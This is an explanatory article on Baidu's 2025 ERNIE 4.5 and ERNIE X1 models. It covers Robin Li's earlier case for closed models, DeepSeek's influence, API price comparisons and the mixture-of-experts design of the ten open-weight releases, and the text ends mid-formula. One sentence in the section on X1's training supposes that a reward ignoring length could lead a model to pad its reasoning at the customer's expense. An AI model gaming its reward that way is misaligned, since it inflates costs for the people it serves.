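# ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE X1: Baidu's 2025 models, their prices and the release of their weights

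## Why Baidu kept its models closed, and why it changed course

ERNIE is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models that Baidu, the operator of China's leading search engine, has developed since 2019. Baidu released two new models, ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE X1, in March 2025, and on 30 June 2025 it let anyone download ten versions of ERNIE 4.5. The June release reversed Baidu's policy of keeping its models closed. Throughout 2024 its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, had argued to staff and at public conferences that open models offer a business very little.

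### Baidu, ERNIE Bot and the basic terms

Baidu was founded in 2000 and earns most of its money from advertising. In the last quarter of 2024, its online marketing revenue fell 7% from a year earlier to 17.9 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion), according to Baidu (2025). Revenue from its AI cloud business, which sells computing power and access to models, grew by 26%. Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, a chatbot built on its ERNIE models, in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few large Chinese companies released a chatbot as early. ERNIE 4.0 followed in October 2023. The Standard's *China's Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open source* notes that Baidu said the model matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Baidu charged chatbot users about $8 a month for it.

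A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one. Developers who want a model inside their own product usually send text to the owner's computers through an application programming interface (API) and pay an API price per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. A model is closed if people can use it only through the owner's apps or this paid API. A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines. Baidu and most of the press call this "open source", although such releases usually leave out the training data. A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Inference is the work of running a finished model, and its cost is important to Li's argument.

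### Li's case for closed models

Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) made the case for closed models in an internal speech on 11 April 2024 and again at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July. He made it at greatest length in a talk to employees that the press reported in September.

Li began by telling staff in April that most open models on the market were small and unproven at large scale, and that the best foundation models in both China and the United States were closed (Liu, 2024, *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says*). This was a fair description of the market that month, but it gave no reason why the market should stay that way, which the rest of Li's argument tries to supply.

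Baidu kept its models closed partly because Li did not believe outsiders would improve them as they improve Linux, the free operating system. Programmers everywhere can read Linux's code, fix its faults and send back the fixes. Li said that people who download a model receive a mass of numbers and cannot tell why the numbers are as they are. Meta, the owner of Facebook, invited outsiders to contribute to its open model Llama, but Meta did the developing. In Shanghai, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), he added that even with the source code, outsiders do not know which data went into the parameters or in what proportions, so they cannot continue the developer's work. They must also do their own fine-tuning and safety training, and once they modify the model, their copy does not benefit from later upgrades to the original.

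Li also held that a closed model must have lower inference costs and respond faster than an open model of equal ability. He asserted this in April, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*, and gave an argument for it in July. At the same number of parameters, he said, closed models are more capable, so an open model can match one only by being larger. A larger model needs more computation for every answer, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) gives the same reasoning.

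In September he added a different argument, about sharing costs, in a talk that Wallstreetcn published in full as *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run a model cost money even when idle. Li said Baidu kept the GPUs behind ERNIE more than 90% busy because many customers shared them and split the bill, including research costs. A firm that installs an open model for itself has no one to share its costs with. Free software was a bargain in the age of Linux because computer buyers had already paid for the computing power. With large models, computing power is the main expense, and an open model doesn't include it.

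The sharing argument is the better of the two, but it holds only if everyone who uses an open model runs it alone. A cloud company can install an open model once, sell access to thousands of customers and keep its GPUs as busy as Baidu's. Li had described the advantage of a shared service over a private installation, and a shared service can run either an open or a closed model.

His last premise concerned money. Keeping models closed gave Baidu a business, and "only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent", he said in the April speech, which TechNode quotes. He also explained why Baidu had not opened ERNIE at its launch in 2023. The company had debated the matter hotly and expected the market to have several open models in any case, so that one more from Baidu would make little difference. (This detail comes from a Kuai Technology report that a forum user, tidb狂热爱好者,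 in *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, reposted.)

Li accepted that open models were useful for research and teaching, since people studying how a large model works need to look inside it. But he saw no advantage in them in commerce, where firms compete on efficiency and cost.

Others in the Chinese industry quickly disagreed. At a Harvard forum that April, Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the security company 360, called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense". Caixin Global's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) says his remarks were widely taken as a reply to Li. Alibaba's business was a stronger argument against Li's position. Caixin Global reported that Alibaba gave away many of its models and used them to promote its cloud services. This gave Alibaba at least a plausible way to earn money from openness, and Baidu sold cloud services too.

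### What DeepSeek's models showed

The models of DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, tested Li's premises. The company released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, both with open weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that R1 could outperform OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1 on several tasks. *Baidu attacks with its new AI models Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1* (Wolfenstein, 2025) gives R1 a narrow lead on two mathematics tests. R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, and 97.3% to 96.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even a rough tie with one of the best closed models meant that open models were not bound to be worse.

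In September Li had warned that developers train towards the tests, so models with equal scores can differ widely in actual use, and he had proposed judging models by their use instead. DeepSeek did very well by that measure. Gordon (2025) reported in *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype* that hundreds of Chinese companies were putting its model into their own products by February. The complaint that open models were small and unproven at scale had held for less than a year.

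DeepSeek also weakened the premise about running costs. Its models matched leading systems while using far less computing power, according to Reuters' *Baidu CEO says more AI spend still needed despite DeepSeek*, and it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, according to the news agency UNB. DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss to win customers, as young companies sometimes do, but its prices made it hard to maintain that an open model must be the more expensive way to buy a given quality. Baidu's own cloud platform, Qianfan, was a counterexample to the argument about idle GPUs. By mid-February it was selling access to both V3 and R1, and an executive told investors that Baidu could run any model on the platform at a highly competitive price.

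Two of Li's premises still held. DeepSeek's own engineers had built V3 and R1, and the public received them finished, as it had received Llama from Meta. Nor did the two releases show that the maker of an open model can pay for the next one. DeepSeek sold access to its models, but so could anyone else with enough GPUs, and Baidu was now doing so. This was roughly the danger Li had pointed to. But these premises were now weaker reasons to keep models closed. If one company working alone can produce an open model as good as the closed ones, the lack of outside help is no great handicap. The question of revenue remained, but it affects a start-up differently from a company that can earn its money from a cloud business.

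### How many people used ERNIE Bot

Baidu said ERNIE Bot had 430 million users in November 2024, but outside firms' monthly figures are much smaller. Aicpb.com, a company that tracks AI products, counted 78.6 million monthly active users in China for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in January 2025, 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 13 million for ERNIE Bot (RTHK, *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source*, 2025). QuestMobile, another tracker, counted 56 million for Doubao in November 2024, 22 million for Moonshot AI's Kimi and about 10 million for ERNIE Bot, which had not grown since June (Peng, *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*).

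Levi Li (2025) points out in *ByteDance outpaces Alibaba, Baidu* that Baidu's 430 million is a count of registered users, which includes people who tried the chatbot once in 2023 and never returned. QuestMobile's monthly figure covers only people who used it in that month, and its number for November implies that about one registered user in forty was active. Downloads were also low, at about 612,000 in December 2024, down from a peak of 1.5 million in September 2023. Doubao had 9.9 million downloads that December.

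The ERNIE models were still widely used. They handled about 1.65 billion API calls a day in December 2024, though that total includes calls from Baidu's own products, and 22% of Baidu's search result pages contained AI-generated material. The weakness was in the chatbot, the one place where people chose ERNIE over a rival, and it began well before DeepSeek's rise. Doubao ran on closed models, yet it overtook ERNIE Bot in downloads during 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Openness therefore cannot explain Doubao's lead, and releasing ERNIE's weights was not guaranteed to reverse it.

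### February 2025

On 11 February, Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that if a company opens its model, many people will be curious enough to try it, and the technology will spread faster. Reuters took this as a softening of his position. He also said that the costs of large language models had fallen by more than 90% within a year (World Governments Summit, *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap*, 2025), but insisted that companies still had to spend heavily on data centres.

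The next day, the press reported that Apple, which needed a Chinese partner for its AI features, had struggled to make Baidu's model work on its phones and was considering other suppliers, above all Alibaba (summarised in Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). On 13 February Alibaba's chairman confirmed that his company was working with Apple. The same day, Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April, citing lower inference costs, and its shares closed about 5.5% higher (Lim, 2025, *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*). On 14 February Baidu announced that it would launch the ERNIE 4.5 series over the coming months and make it open source from 30 June.

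Baidu also built DeepSeek's R1 into its main product, its search engine. By 20 February it had announced that it would add DeepSeek's model to its services alongside ERNIE's own "deep search" function (TechNode, 2025).

Li gave his reasons on a call with financial analysts on 18 February. He said one lesson of DeepSeek was that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption" (Baidu's *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*). He also said that a free ERNIE Bot would let people compare it with its rivals on equal terms, and that the decision rested on "deep confidence in our technology leadership".

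Much of the press instead concluded that DeepSeek had forced Baidu to change course. Caixin Global made this claim in the title of *DeepSeek’s Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025), and Dao Insights reported that some saw the free chatbot as an admission of defeat. The timing supports this reading, since Baidu announced both changes within weeks of R1's release, and Li acknowledged on the call that ERNIE's last major upgrade dated from October 2023. The remark about technology leadership is hard to reconcile with the fact that Baidu had just added a competitor's model to its search engine. Even Li's stated reason, that the change would help adoption, implies that adoption was too low. In *China’s Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move*, Sriram and Mo also linked his answer to ERNIE's struggle to win users.

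"Forced" is a little too strong, though. Baidu gave up very little by dropping the subscription: ERNIE Bot had earned less than $500,000 from in-app purchases and subscriptions since its launch, according to a Sensor Tower estimate cited by Levi Li. The money came from cloud services. Baidu's executives told analysts that customers who began by paying for API calls tended to go on to buy more of these services, and that revenue related to generative AI had nearly tripled in 2024. A company in that position can give a model away and hope to earn from the computing that people need to run it, as Alibaba was already doing. Most likely, pressure from DeepSeek determined when Baidu moved, and Baidu could afford to do so because of its cloud business.

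Li also retreated less than the headlines suggested. He now granted that openness spreads a model faster, which he had hardly mentioned in his 2024 speeches. But on the call he did not withdraw his earlier claims about running costs or about who improves a model once it is public, and he repeated his view that any model, open or closed, has value only through its applications. The promise concerned a model that no customer had yet used and a date four and a half months away, so Baidu could first sell ERNIE 4.5 as a closed product, which it did from March.

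## ERNIE 4.5, ERNIE X1 and the Turbo versions: what they did and what they cost

Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE X1 on 16 March 2025. On the same day it made every tier of ERNIE Bot free, about two weeks before the date it had announced in February, so anyone could try both models in the chatbot. Fortune (2025) described the launch as an apparent bid to regain momentum against rivals such as DeepSeek. Developers could buy ERNIE 4.5 through Qianfan immediately, but Baidu said only that X1 would reach the platform "soon".

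### What the two models did

ERNIE 4.5 was the general-purpose model. It took in text, images, audio and video, and Baidu called it "natively" multimodal, meaning that a single model handles all four, where many other systems process each separately. Baidu's examples included internet memes and satirical cartoons, in which the joke depends on how the words and the picture fit together. *Baidu unveils two new AI models* (Fan, 2025) reported that it could generate images, audio and video as well as text. *Baidu's New ERNIE X1 and 4.5 Models* (Glover, 2025) described it as designed to convert one kind of material into another, such as text into audio.

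Developers using ERNIE 4.5 had a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 64,000 each for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. VentureBeat (2025) called ERNIE 4.5's figure "astonishingly low". It estimated that 128,000 tokens fill a 250-page novel, so 8,000 come to about sixteen pages. That was enough to answer a customer's question about a bill, but too little for a long contract.

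X1 was the reasoning model, and it could also use tools, which are programs outside the model. The model writes a search query or a few lines of code, another system runs them, and the result is added to the model's text for the next step. X1's tools included web search, a code interpreter, a document reader, a web page reader, image understanding and image generation. It could also use some of Baidu's own services, such as an academic search engine and look-ups of business and franchise information. Someone comparing two restaurant franchises could, in principle, have X1 find the fees, calculate how long each would take to pay back, and write up the answer.

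### How Baidu trained X1

Baidu named three main methods behind X1: "progressive reinforcement learning", "end-to-end training" that joined "chains of thought and action", and a "unified multi-faceted reward system". Glover reports that Baidu gave no technical details beyond the names and did not reply to a request for comment. The names correspond to familiar ideas, so we can guess what they mean.

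In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the highly rated ones more likely. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of reasoning models do much of this with "verifiable rewards", using tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. "Progressive" suggests training in stages, probably from easier tasks to harder ones. A good reason to start with easier tasks is that if a model fails a problem on every attempt, all its attempts get the same score, and it learns nothing about which was better.

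A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes, and a chain of action would be its series of tool calls. A developer could train these two skills separately and connect them afterwards. "End-to-end" training would instead score only the final result and use that score to train every step that led to it, including the decisions about when to search and when to calculate. In the franchise example, a correct answer would reinforce both the search and the arithmetic.

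The reward system has to combine several qualities into one score, because training works by raising a single number. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but a short story or a summary has to be judged in other ways, and a developer may also want to reward factual accuracy or correct use of tools. The weight given to each quality greatly affects how the model behaves. For example, if the score rewards correct answers and ignores length, the model may learn to write very long chains of thought, which the customer pays for.

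Baidu gave slightly more detail in September 2025, when it released X1.1, an update to X1. It had trained X1 from ERNIE 4.5, and for X1.1 it used "mixed" reinforcement learning to improve general tasks and tool-using tasks together, according to GMT8 Press's *Wenxin Large Model X1.1 Deep Thinking Model Released* (2025). (Wenxin is ERNIE's Chinese name.) These details aren't enough for an outsider to repeat or check the work. DeepSeek, by contrast, had published a technical report on R1 along with the weights.

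### The prices

Baidu quoted its launch prices per thousand tokens. The table shows them per million and also includes the Turbo versions, which followed on 25 April, and the models Baidu chose for comparison.

| Model | Type | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | general | 4 | 16 |
| ERNIE X1 | reasoning | 2 | 8 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | general | 0.8 | 3.2 |
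| ERNIE X1 Turbo | reasoning | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 4 | 16 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | general | $75 (about 550 yuan) | $150 (about 1,100 yuan) |

The March prices come from Glover and the Turbo prices from Baidu (2025). The V3 prices, from TechNode (2025), are those that applied after a DeepSeek promotion ended on 8 February. For R1, Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek R1* lists 4 and 16 yuan, which agrees with the dollar prices DeepSeek (2025) announced at launch. China Telecom's cloud service, CTyun, listed the same prices for both DeepSeek models. The table leaves out DeepSeek's discount for input that its servers had recently processed and stored, which cost only 0.5 yuan per million tokens for V3. The GPT-4.5 figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*.

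X1 cost half as much as ERNIE 4.5, even though Baidu had trained it from that model. If X1 kept the same size, each token cost Baidu about the same to produce with either model. The most likely explanation is that Baidu set X1's price by halving R1's.

### Baidu's claims in March

Baidu said that X1 performed on a par with R1 at half the price. X1's list prices were half of R1's, but on 26 February DeepSeek had announced a discount between 12.30 and 8.30 a.m. Beijing time. R1 cost 75% less during those hours and V3 50% less, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). Both models then cost 1 yuan for input and 4 for output, so at night R1 was half the price of X1. Companies could use the discount for work that could be done overnight, such as summarising documents, but not for answering customers' questions during the day.

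Baidu was also selling DeepSeek's own models for less than DeepSeek did. Qianfan had offered R1 and V3 since 3 February at prices as low as 30–50% of the official rates, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu Cloud Slashes Inference Costs*, a post from Baidu's engineers. Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* also mentions a free trial period. At half the official rate, R1 on Qianfan would have cost the same as X1, so if that offer was still open in March, Baidu's cloud customers saved nothing by choosing X1.

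Baidu compared ERNIE 4.5 with GPT-4.5 and said its model cost 1% as much. That is about right. At about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, ERNIE 4.5's input price was 0.7% of GPT-4.5's and its output price was 1.5%. But GPT-4.5 was exceptionally expensive. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compares its prices of $75 for input and $150 for output with the $2.50 and $10 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, an older model that took the same kinds of input. ERNIE 4.5 was still much cheaper than GPT-4o, at about 22% of the price.

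ERNIE 4.5 cost twice as much as V3, the obvious Chinese comparison. A customer might reasonably pay extra for a model that could handle pictures and sound, but for ordinary text Baidu was charging double for a model with an eighth of V3's context window. This was awkward for Li's 2024 argument about running costs, since in March the open model was the cheaper of the two.

### What one request cost

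Suppose a developer sends a reasoning model 1,000 tokens and gets 5,000 back. Apidog's *Models & Pricing* (2025), a copy of DeepSeek's billing rules, explains that the output count includes the whole chain of thought and the final answer, both billed at the same rate. Most of the 5,000 tokens may therefore be intermediate steps. At R1's daytime price, the input costs 0.004 yuan and the output 0.080 yuan, a total of 0.084 yuan. The same token counts would cost 0.042 yuan with X1, and 0.021 yuan with either X1 Turbo or R1 at night.

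Output makes up about 95% of the bill, so the length of the answer matters nearly as much as the price per token. If X1 needed 10,000 tokens for a task that R1 finished in 5,000, its bill would rise to 0.082 yuan and its half-price advantage would almost disappear. At 10,250 tokens, the two would cost the same. X1 Turbo could write about four times as much as R1 before it cost more at daytime prices. CTyun also warns that models divide text into tokens differently, so identical answers can produce different counts. A buyer would have had to run both models on the same work and compare the bills to find out which was cheaper.

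### The Turbo versions

Baidu cut its prices forty days after the launch. On 25 April, at its annual developer conference in Wuhan, Li introduced ERNIE 4.5 Turbo at a fifth of ERNIE 4.5's price and ERNIE X1 Turbo at half of X1's. Baidu said both were better than the originals and that 4.5 Turbo in particular responded faster. It made both free in ERNIE Bot.

Baidu did compare its general-purpose model with V3 now that the comparison was favourable, saying that 4.5 Turbo cost 40% as much. This is correct, as 4.5 Turbo's prices were 0.8 and 3.2 yuan and V3's were 2 and 8. Jiang, in *Baidu offers new AI models with enhanced features*, wrote that 4.5 Turbo cost about 40% less than V3, which would make its prices 1.2 and 4.8 yuan. TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025) reports the comparison correctly. X1 Turbo cost a quarter of R1's list price, as Baidu said,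 and the same as R1's night-time price.

Baidu also kept its price comparison with GPT-4.5, putting 4.5 Turbo at 0.2% of that model's price. But in the same release it compared 4.5 Turbo's abilities with those of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had just released at $2 and $8. 4.5 Turbo's price was about 5.5% of GPT-4.1's. OpenAI had by then decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 in July, according to *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*.

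The low Turbo price also covered less than the launch suggested. Baidu promoted 4.5 Turbo as multimodal, but according to LLM Reference, the API version at that price handles only text, and reading images requires a separate model, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo VL. LLM Reference's *Baidu Qianfan Models* lists the VL version at $0.44 for input and $1.33 for output, against $0.12 and $0.47 for the text version. The VL version therefore costs more than V3, which has list prices of about $0.27 and $1.09.

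DeepSeek ended its night discount in September 2025 and raised some of its prices, as Business Today reported in *DeepSeek launches V3.1 update, raising prices and targeting next-gen AI agents* (2025). DeepSeek brought back cheaper off-peak hours in August 2026. Baidu's prices also stopped falling. X1.1 cost the same as X1 Turbo, and LLM Reference's catalogue lists the later ERNIE 5.0 at $0.89 and $3.54, about 50% above the original ERNIE 4.5.

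### Li's criticisms of DeepSeek

At the conference, Li credited DeepSeek with advancing AI applications but also criticized it. *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* (Chang and Chen, 2025) reports his complaints that it handled only text, was "slow and expensive" compared with other leading Chinese models, and made things up too often. Baidu said the Turbo models would solve these same four problems, so his criticism also promoted Baidu's own products. Even so, the conference included a session on DeepSeek.

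Li was right that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled only text. Alibaba Cloud lists text as R1's only output, and even V3.1, released that August, could not take images, audio or video, according to Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1*. Li also said that the market for text models was shrinking. He may have been seeing this among Baidu's cloud customers, who were increasingly asking for multimodal models, but Chinese companies had spent the previous three months rushing to adopt a text model. Baidu's cheapest version of 4.5 Turbo was also a text model.

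"Slow" was a fair description of DeepSeek's own service, at least by day. Demand had strained its servers, which is why it offered the night discount, as Chen reports in *AI by night*. The criticism applies less to the models, because anyone could run R1, and its speed depended heavily on the equipment and on how many users shared it. Tests on two recent Nvidia chips, in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, range from 14 to 272 tokens per second for each user. On one of the chips, going from 143 to 207 tokens per second raised the cost of a million tokens from $2.16 to $5.80. Baidu's own engineers had described how they made R1 and V3 respond faster on Qianfan.

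At list prices, the claim that DeepSeek was expensive had become true that same day. Until then, DeepSeek's V3 had cost half as much as ERNIE 4.5, while its R1 had cost twice as much as X1 during the day and half as much as X1 at night.

His complaint about invented facts, or hallucinations, is the hardest to assess, because Chang and Chen report no measurements to support the claim that DeepSeek made more of them than its rivals. In September Baidu said that X1.1 had improved on X1's factual accuracy by 34.8%, which suggests that Baidu's own reasoning model had also been getting a good deal wrong.

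### Applications over models

In Wuhan, Li mainly argued that models matter less than what people build with them. "Without practical applications, neither advanced chips nor sophisticated models hold value," he said. He had argued much the same in 2024, and it fitted Baidu's situation. The company had struggled to win users for its chatbot, but its document service, Baidu Wenku, had 97 million monthly users of its AI features and, by Baidu's count, 40 million paying users. If models become cheap and plentiful, a company with products like Wenku loses little by cutting the price of its model or eventually giving it away.

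The developers in the audience had reason to doubt Li. Companies had released or updated more than a hundred large models in the previous two quarters, he said, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*, and developers feared that the next one would make their work obsolete. Li admitted that a better model can make an application redundant. If so, the companies that make models have more power than his slogan allowed. He advised developers to find the right use, pick the right model and learn a little about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on their own examples. Baidu was also competing with its audience. At the same event it released Xinxiang, an app that could carry out 200 types of task, from travel planning to office work, and said it planned to raise the number to more than 100,000.

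## How the ten open ERNIE 4.5 models work

Baidu released the ten open models on 30 June 2025, the date it had promised in February. They comprise five designs, each in a base and a post-trained version. The base version has only gone through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Baidu trained the post-trained version further to follow instructions.

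### What Baidu released

| Design | Input | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | 80 GB GPUs needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | text | 300 billion | 47 billion | 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | text | 21 billion | 3 billion | 1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B | text, images, video | 424 billion | 47 billion | 16 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | text, images, video | 28 billion | 3 billion | 1 |
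| ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | text | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion | 1 |

"VL" stands for vision-language. The GPU counts for the four larger designs come from *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT* and *ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-PT*, two guides by vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. The smallest model needs about 0.6 GB.

Baidu released all the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, provided they keep the licence and copyright notices. The models are on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). Baidu provided one version of the weights for PyTorch, the framework most developers use, and another for its own framework, PaddlePaddle.

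Baidu also published code for running the models, a technical report and a training toolkit called ERNIEKit. Baidu says the toolkit's low-precision method cuts the minimum hardware for fine-tuning the 300B model from 96 GPUs to 16. In 2024 Li had complained that users of open models must do their own fine-tuning, which ERNIEKit makes cheaper. He had also objected that open models come without their training data, and Baidu did not release the data for these models either.

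Baidu did not release X1's weights. The open models write only text and cannot handle audio, which Baidu had advertised in March as one of ERNIE 4.5's abilities. The model cards, which describe each model on Hugging Face, do not identify which open model, if any, is the ERNIE 4.5 or 4.5 Turbo that Baidu sold. The four larger designs clearly differ from the March product in at least their context window, which is 131,072 tokens, about sixteen times what developers got through the API at launch.

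### Mixture of experts

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately. In a dense model every token uses all the parameters. The 0.3B model is dense, and Hugging Face's *Ernie 4.5* describes it as a standard Llama design. The other four designs use a mixture of experts (MoE). They replace the feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and add a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

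Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, give the usual formula. For a token vector *x*, the layer computes

*w* = softmax(*xR*ᵀ)

*y* = Σ *wᵢEᵢ*(*x*), summed over the *K* experts with the largest weights.

The router's matrix *R* has one row for each expert. The router multiplies *x* by each row to get a score for that expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output *y* is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. According to the settings in Hugging Face's *Ernie 4.5 VL MoE*, ERNIE also rescales the chosen experts' weights so that they add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.75 and 0.25.

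Baidu says the 300B model has 54 layers and uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token. (Its model card also lists 64 vision experts, but this looks like a copying error from the 424B model, since the 300B model takes only text.) The experts' share of the model can be calculated from its total of 300 billion parameters and the 47 billion it uses for each token. Let *E* be the parameters in all the experts and *S* those that every token uses, such as the attention parameters. Then *E* + *S* = 300 billion. Each token uses an eighth of the experts, so *E*/8 + *S* = 47 billion. Subtracting gives 7*E*/8 = 253 billion, so *E* is about 289 billion, or more than 96% of the model, and *S* is about 11 billion.

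The idle experts still take up memory, because the next token may need them. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters roughly determine how much computation it does. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. The 300B ERNIE model needs only 45% as much memory as V3 at the same precision, but it does 27% more computation. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so ERNIE needs about 94 billion operations per token and V3 about 74 billion.

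Which model is cheaper to run depends on the buyer. A cloud company can spread the cost of memory over many customers, so it will care more about computation, which favours V3. A firm installing a model for itself has to buy all the memory up front. At 8 bits per parameter, ERNIE needs 300 GB and fits on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, while V3 needs 671 GB and does not fit. At least in its memory needs, the open ERNIE suited the lone user whose costs Li had worried about in 2024.

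### Separate experts for text and images

Each MoE layer of the vision-language models has one set of 64 experts for text and another set of 64 for images and video. Every token carries a label for its type. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.ernie_vl.modeling_ernie45_vl.model*, which documents a version for NVIDIA's training software, shows that this label alone determines which set is used. The router then picks experts within that set. Baidu calls this "modality-isolated routing", where a modality is a kind of input such as text or images.

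Suppose a user sends the 28B model a photograph of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels and asks what a sign in it says. The model handles the request in these steps:

1. A vision transformer, a separate network of 32 layers, divides the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, 6,400 in all, and computes a vector for each.
2. An adapter merges each block of four neighbouring squares into one token, which leaves 1,600 image tokens. For video it also merges pairs of frames.
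3. The image tokens join the tokens of the question, and both pass through the same attention. Here the question can draw on the picture.
4. Each text token then goes to six text experts and each image token to six vision experts. Two further experts process every token, whatever its type.
5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4 through its 28 layers and writes its answer as text.

Attention also needs the position of each piece of the picture. NVIDIA's documentation describes three coordinates for every token: time, height and width. For a text token, all three equal its place in the sequence.

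The vision experts are smaller than the text experts. In the 28B model, a text expert has an inner width of 1,536 and a vision expert 512, according to Hugging Face. Each expert consists of three matrices, and the model's vectors have 2,560 numbers, so a vision expert has 3 × 2,560 × 512, or about 3.9 million, parameters. With 64 vision experts in each of 28 layers, the total is about 7 billion parameters. That is also the difference in size between the 28B model and the 21B text model, which suggests that the 28B model is essentially the 21B model with vision experts added.

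The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the large pair. The 424B model has 124 billion more parameters than the 300B model. If nearly all of these are in the vision experts, an image token uses about an eighth of them, or 15.5 billion, plus the 11 billion that every token uses. That makes about 26 billion, compared with 47 billion for a text token. Using fewer parameters per image token is useful because a single picture can produce up to 6,177 tokens under the default settings.

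### Training the experts

Baidu trained the vision-language models in three stages, according to the 424B model's card. The first two stages trained only the text parameters, teaching the model language and then how to handle long texts. In the third, Baidu added the vision transformer, the adapter and the vision experts, and trained on images and video as well as text. The vision experts have their own parameters, so learning from images does not overwrite the text experts. Text and vision tokens share the attention layers, so those layers lack this protection if they are still being trained in the third stage.

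Two additions to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, deal with particular problems. The "router orthogonal loss" is meant to keep the experts distinct. If two experts have nearly the same row in the router's matrix, they receive the same tokens and learn the same things, which wastes one of them. Lv and colleagues, who work at ByteDance and Renmin University, write the condition that this loss pursues as

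*R̂R̂*ᵀ = *I*,

where *R̂* is the router's matrix with every row scaled to length 1 and *I* is the identity matrix. In other words, any two different rows should be at right angles.

They tested the loss on their own 3-billion-parameter text model, which used 8 of 64 experts like the 300B ERNIE, and found only limited gains. Without it, the router's rows were already nearly perpendicular, mostly at angles between 81 and 99 degrees, so the loss had little to correct. They add that perpendicular rows do not guarantee that the experts differ. They are promoting a competing method, and they say that other models' routers may be less well spread, so ERNIE may have gained more. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that this loss contributed much to ERNIE's performance.

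The other addition is a "multimodal token-balanced loss", which Baidu names in its model cards without giving a formula. In the photograph example, 1,600 image tokens accompany a question of perhaps ten tokens, and the proportions vary greatly from one training example to the next. The loss presumably adjusts the weight of each example so that the mix of pictures and text in a batch does not determine how much the model learns from either.

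Baidu says that with these measures, text and images improve each other. To show this, it would have to train the same model with and without images, or with and without separate experts, and compare the results. The model cards include no such comparison.

### Post-training and the thinking mode

The base models continue a text and are mainly useful to developers who want to train them further. Baidu made the post-trained versions by starting with supervised fine-tuning and then using either direct preference optimization (DPO) or its own method, unified preference optimization (UPO). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests.

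DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. For a better answer *a* and a worse answer *b*, it reduces

−log σ(β[log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))]),

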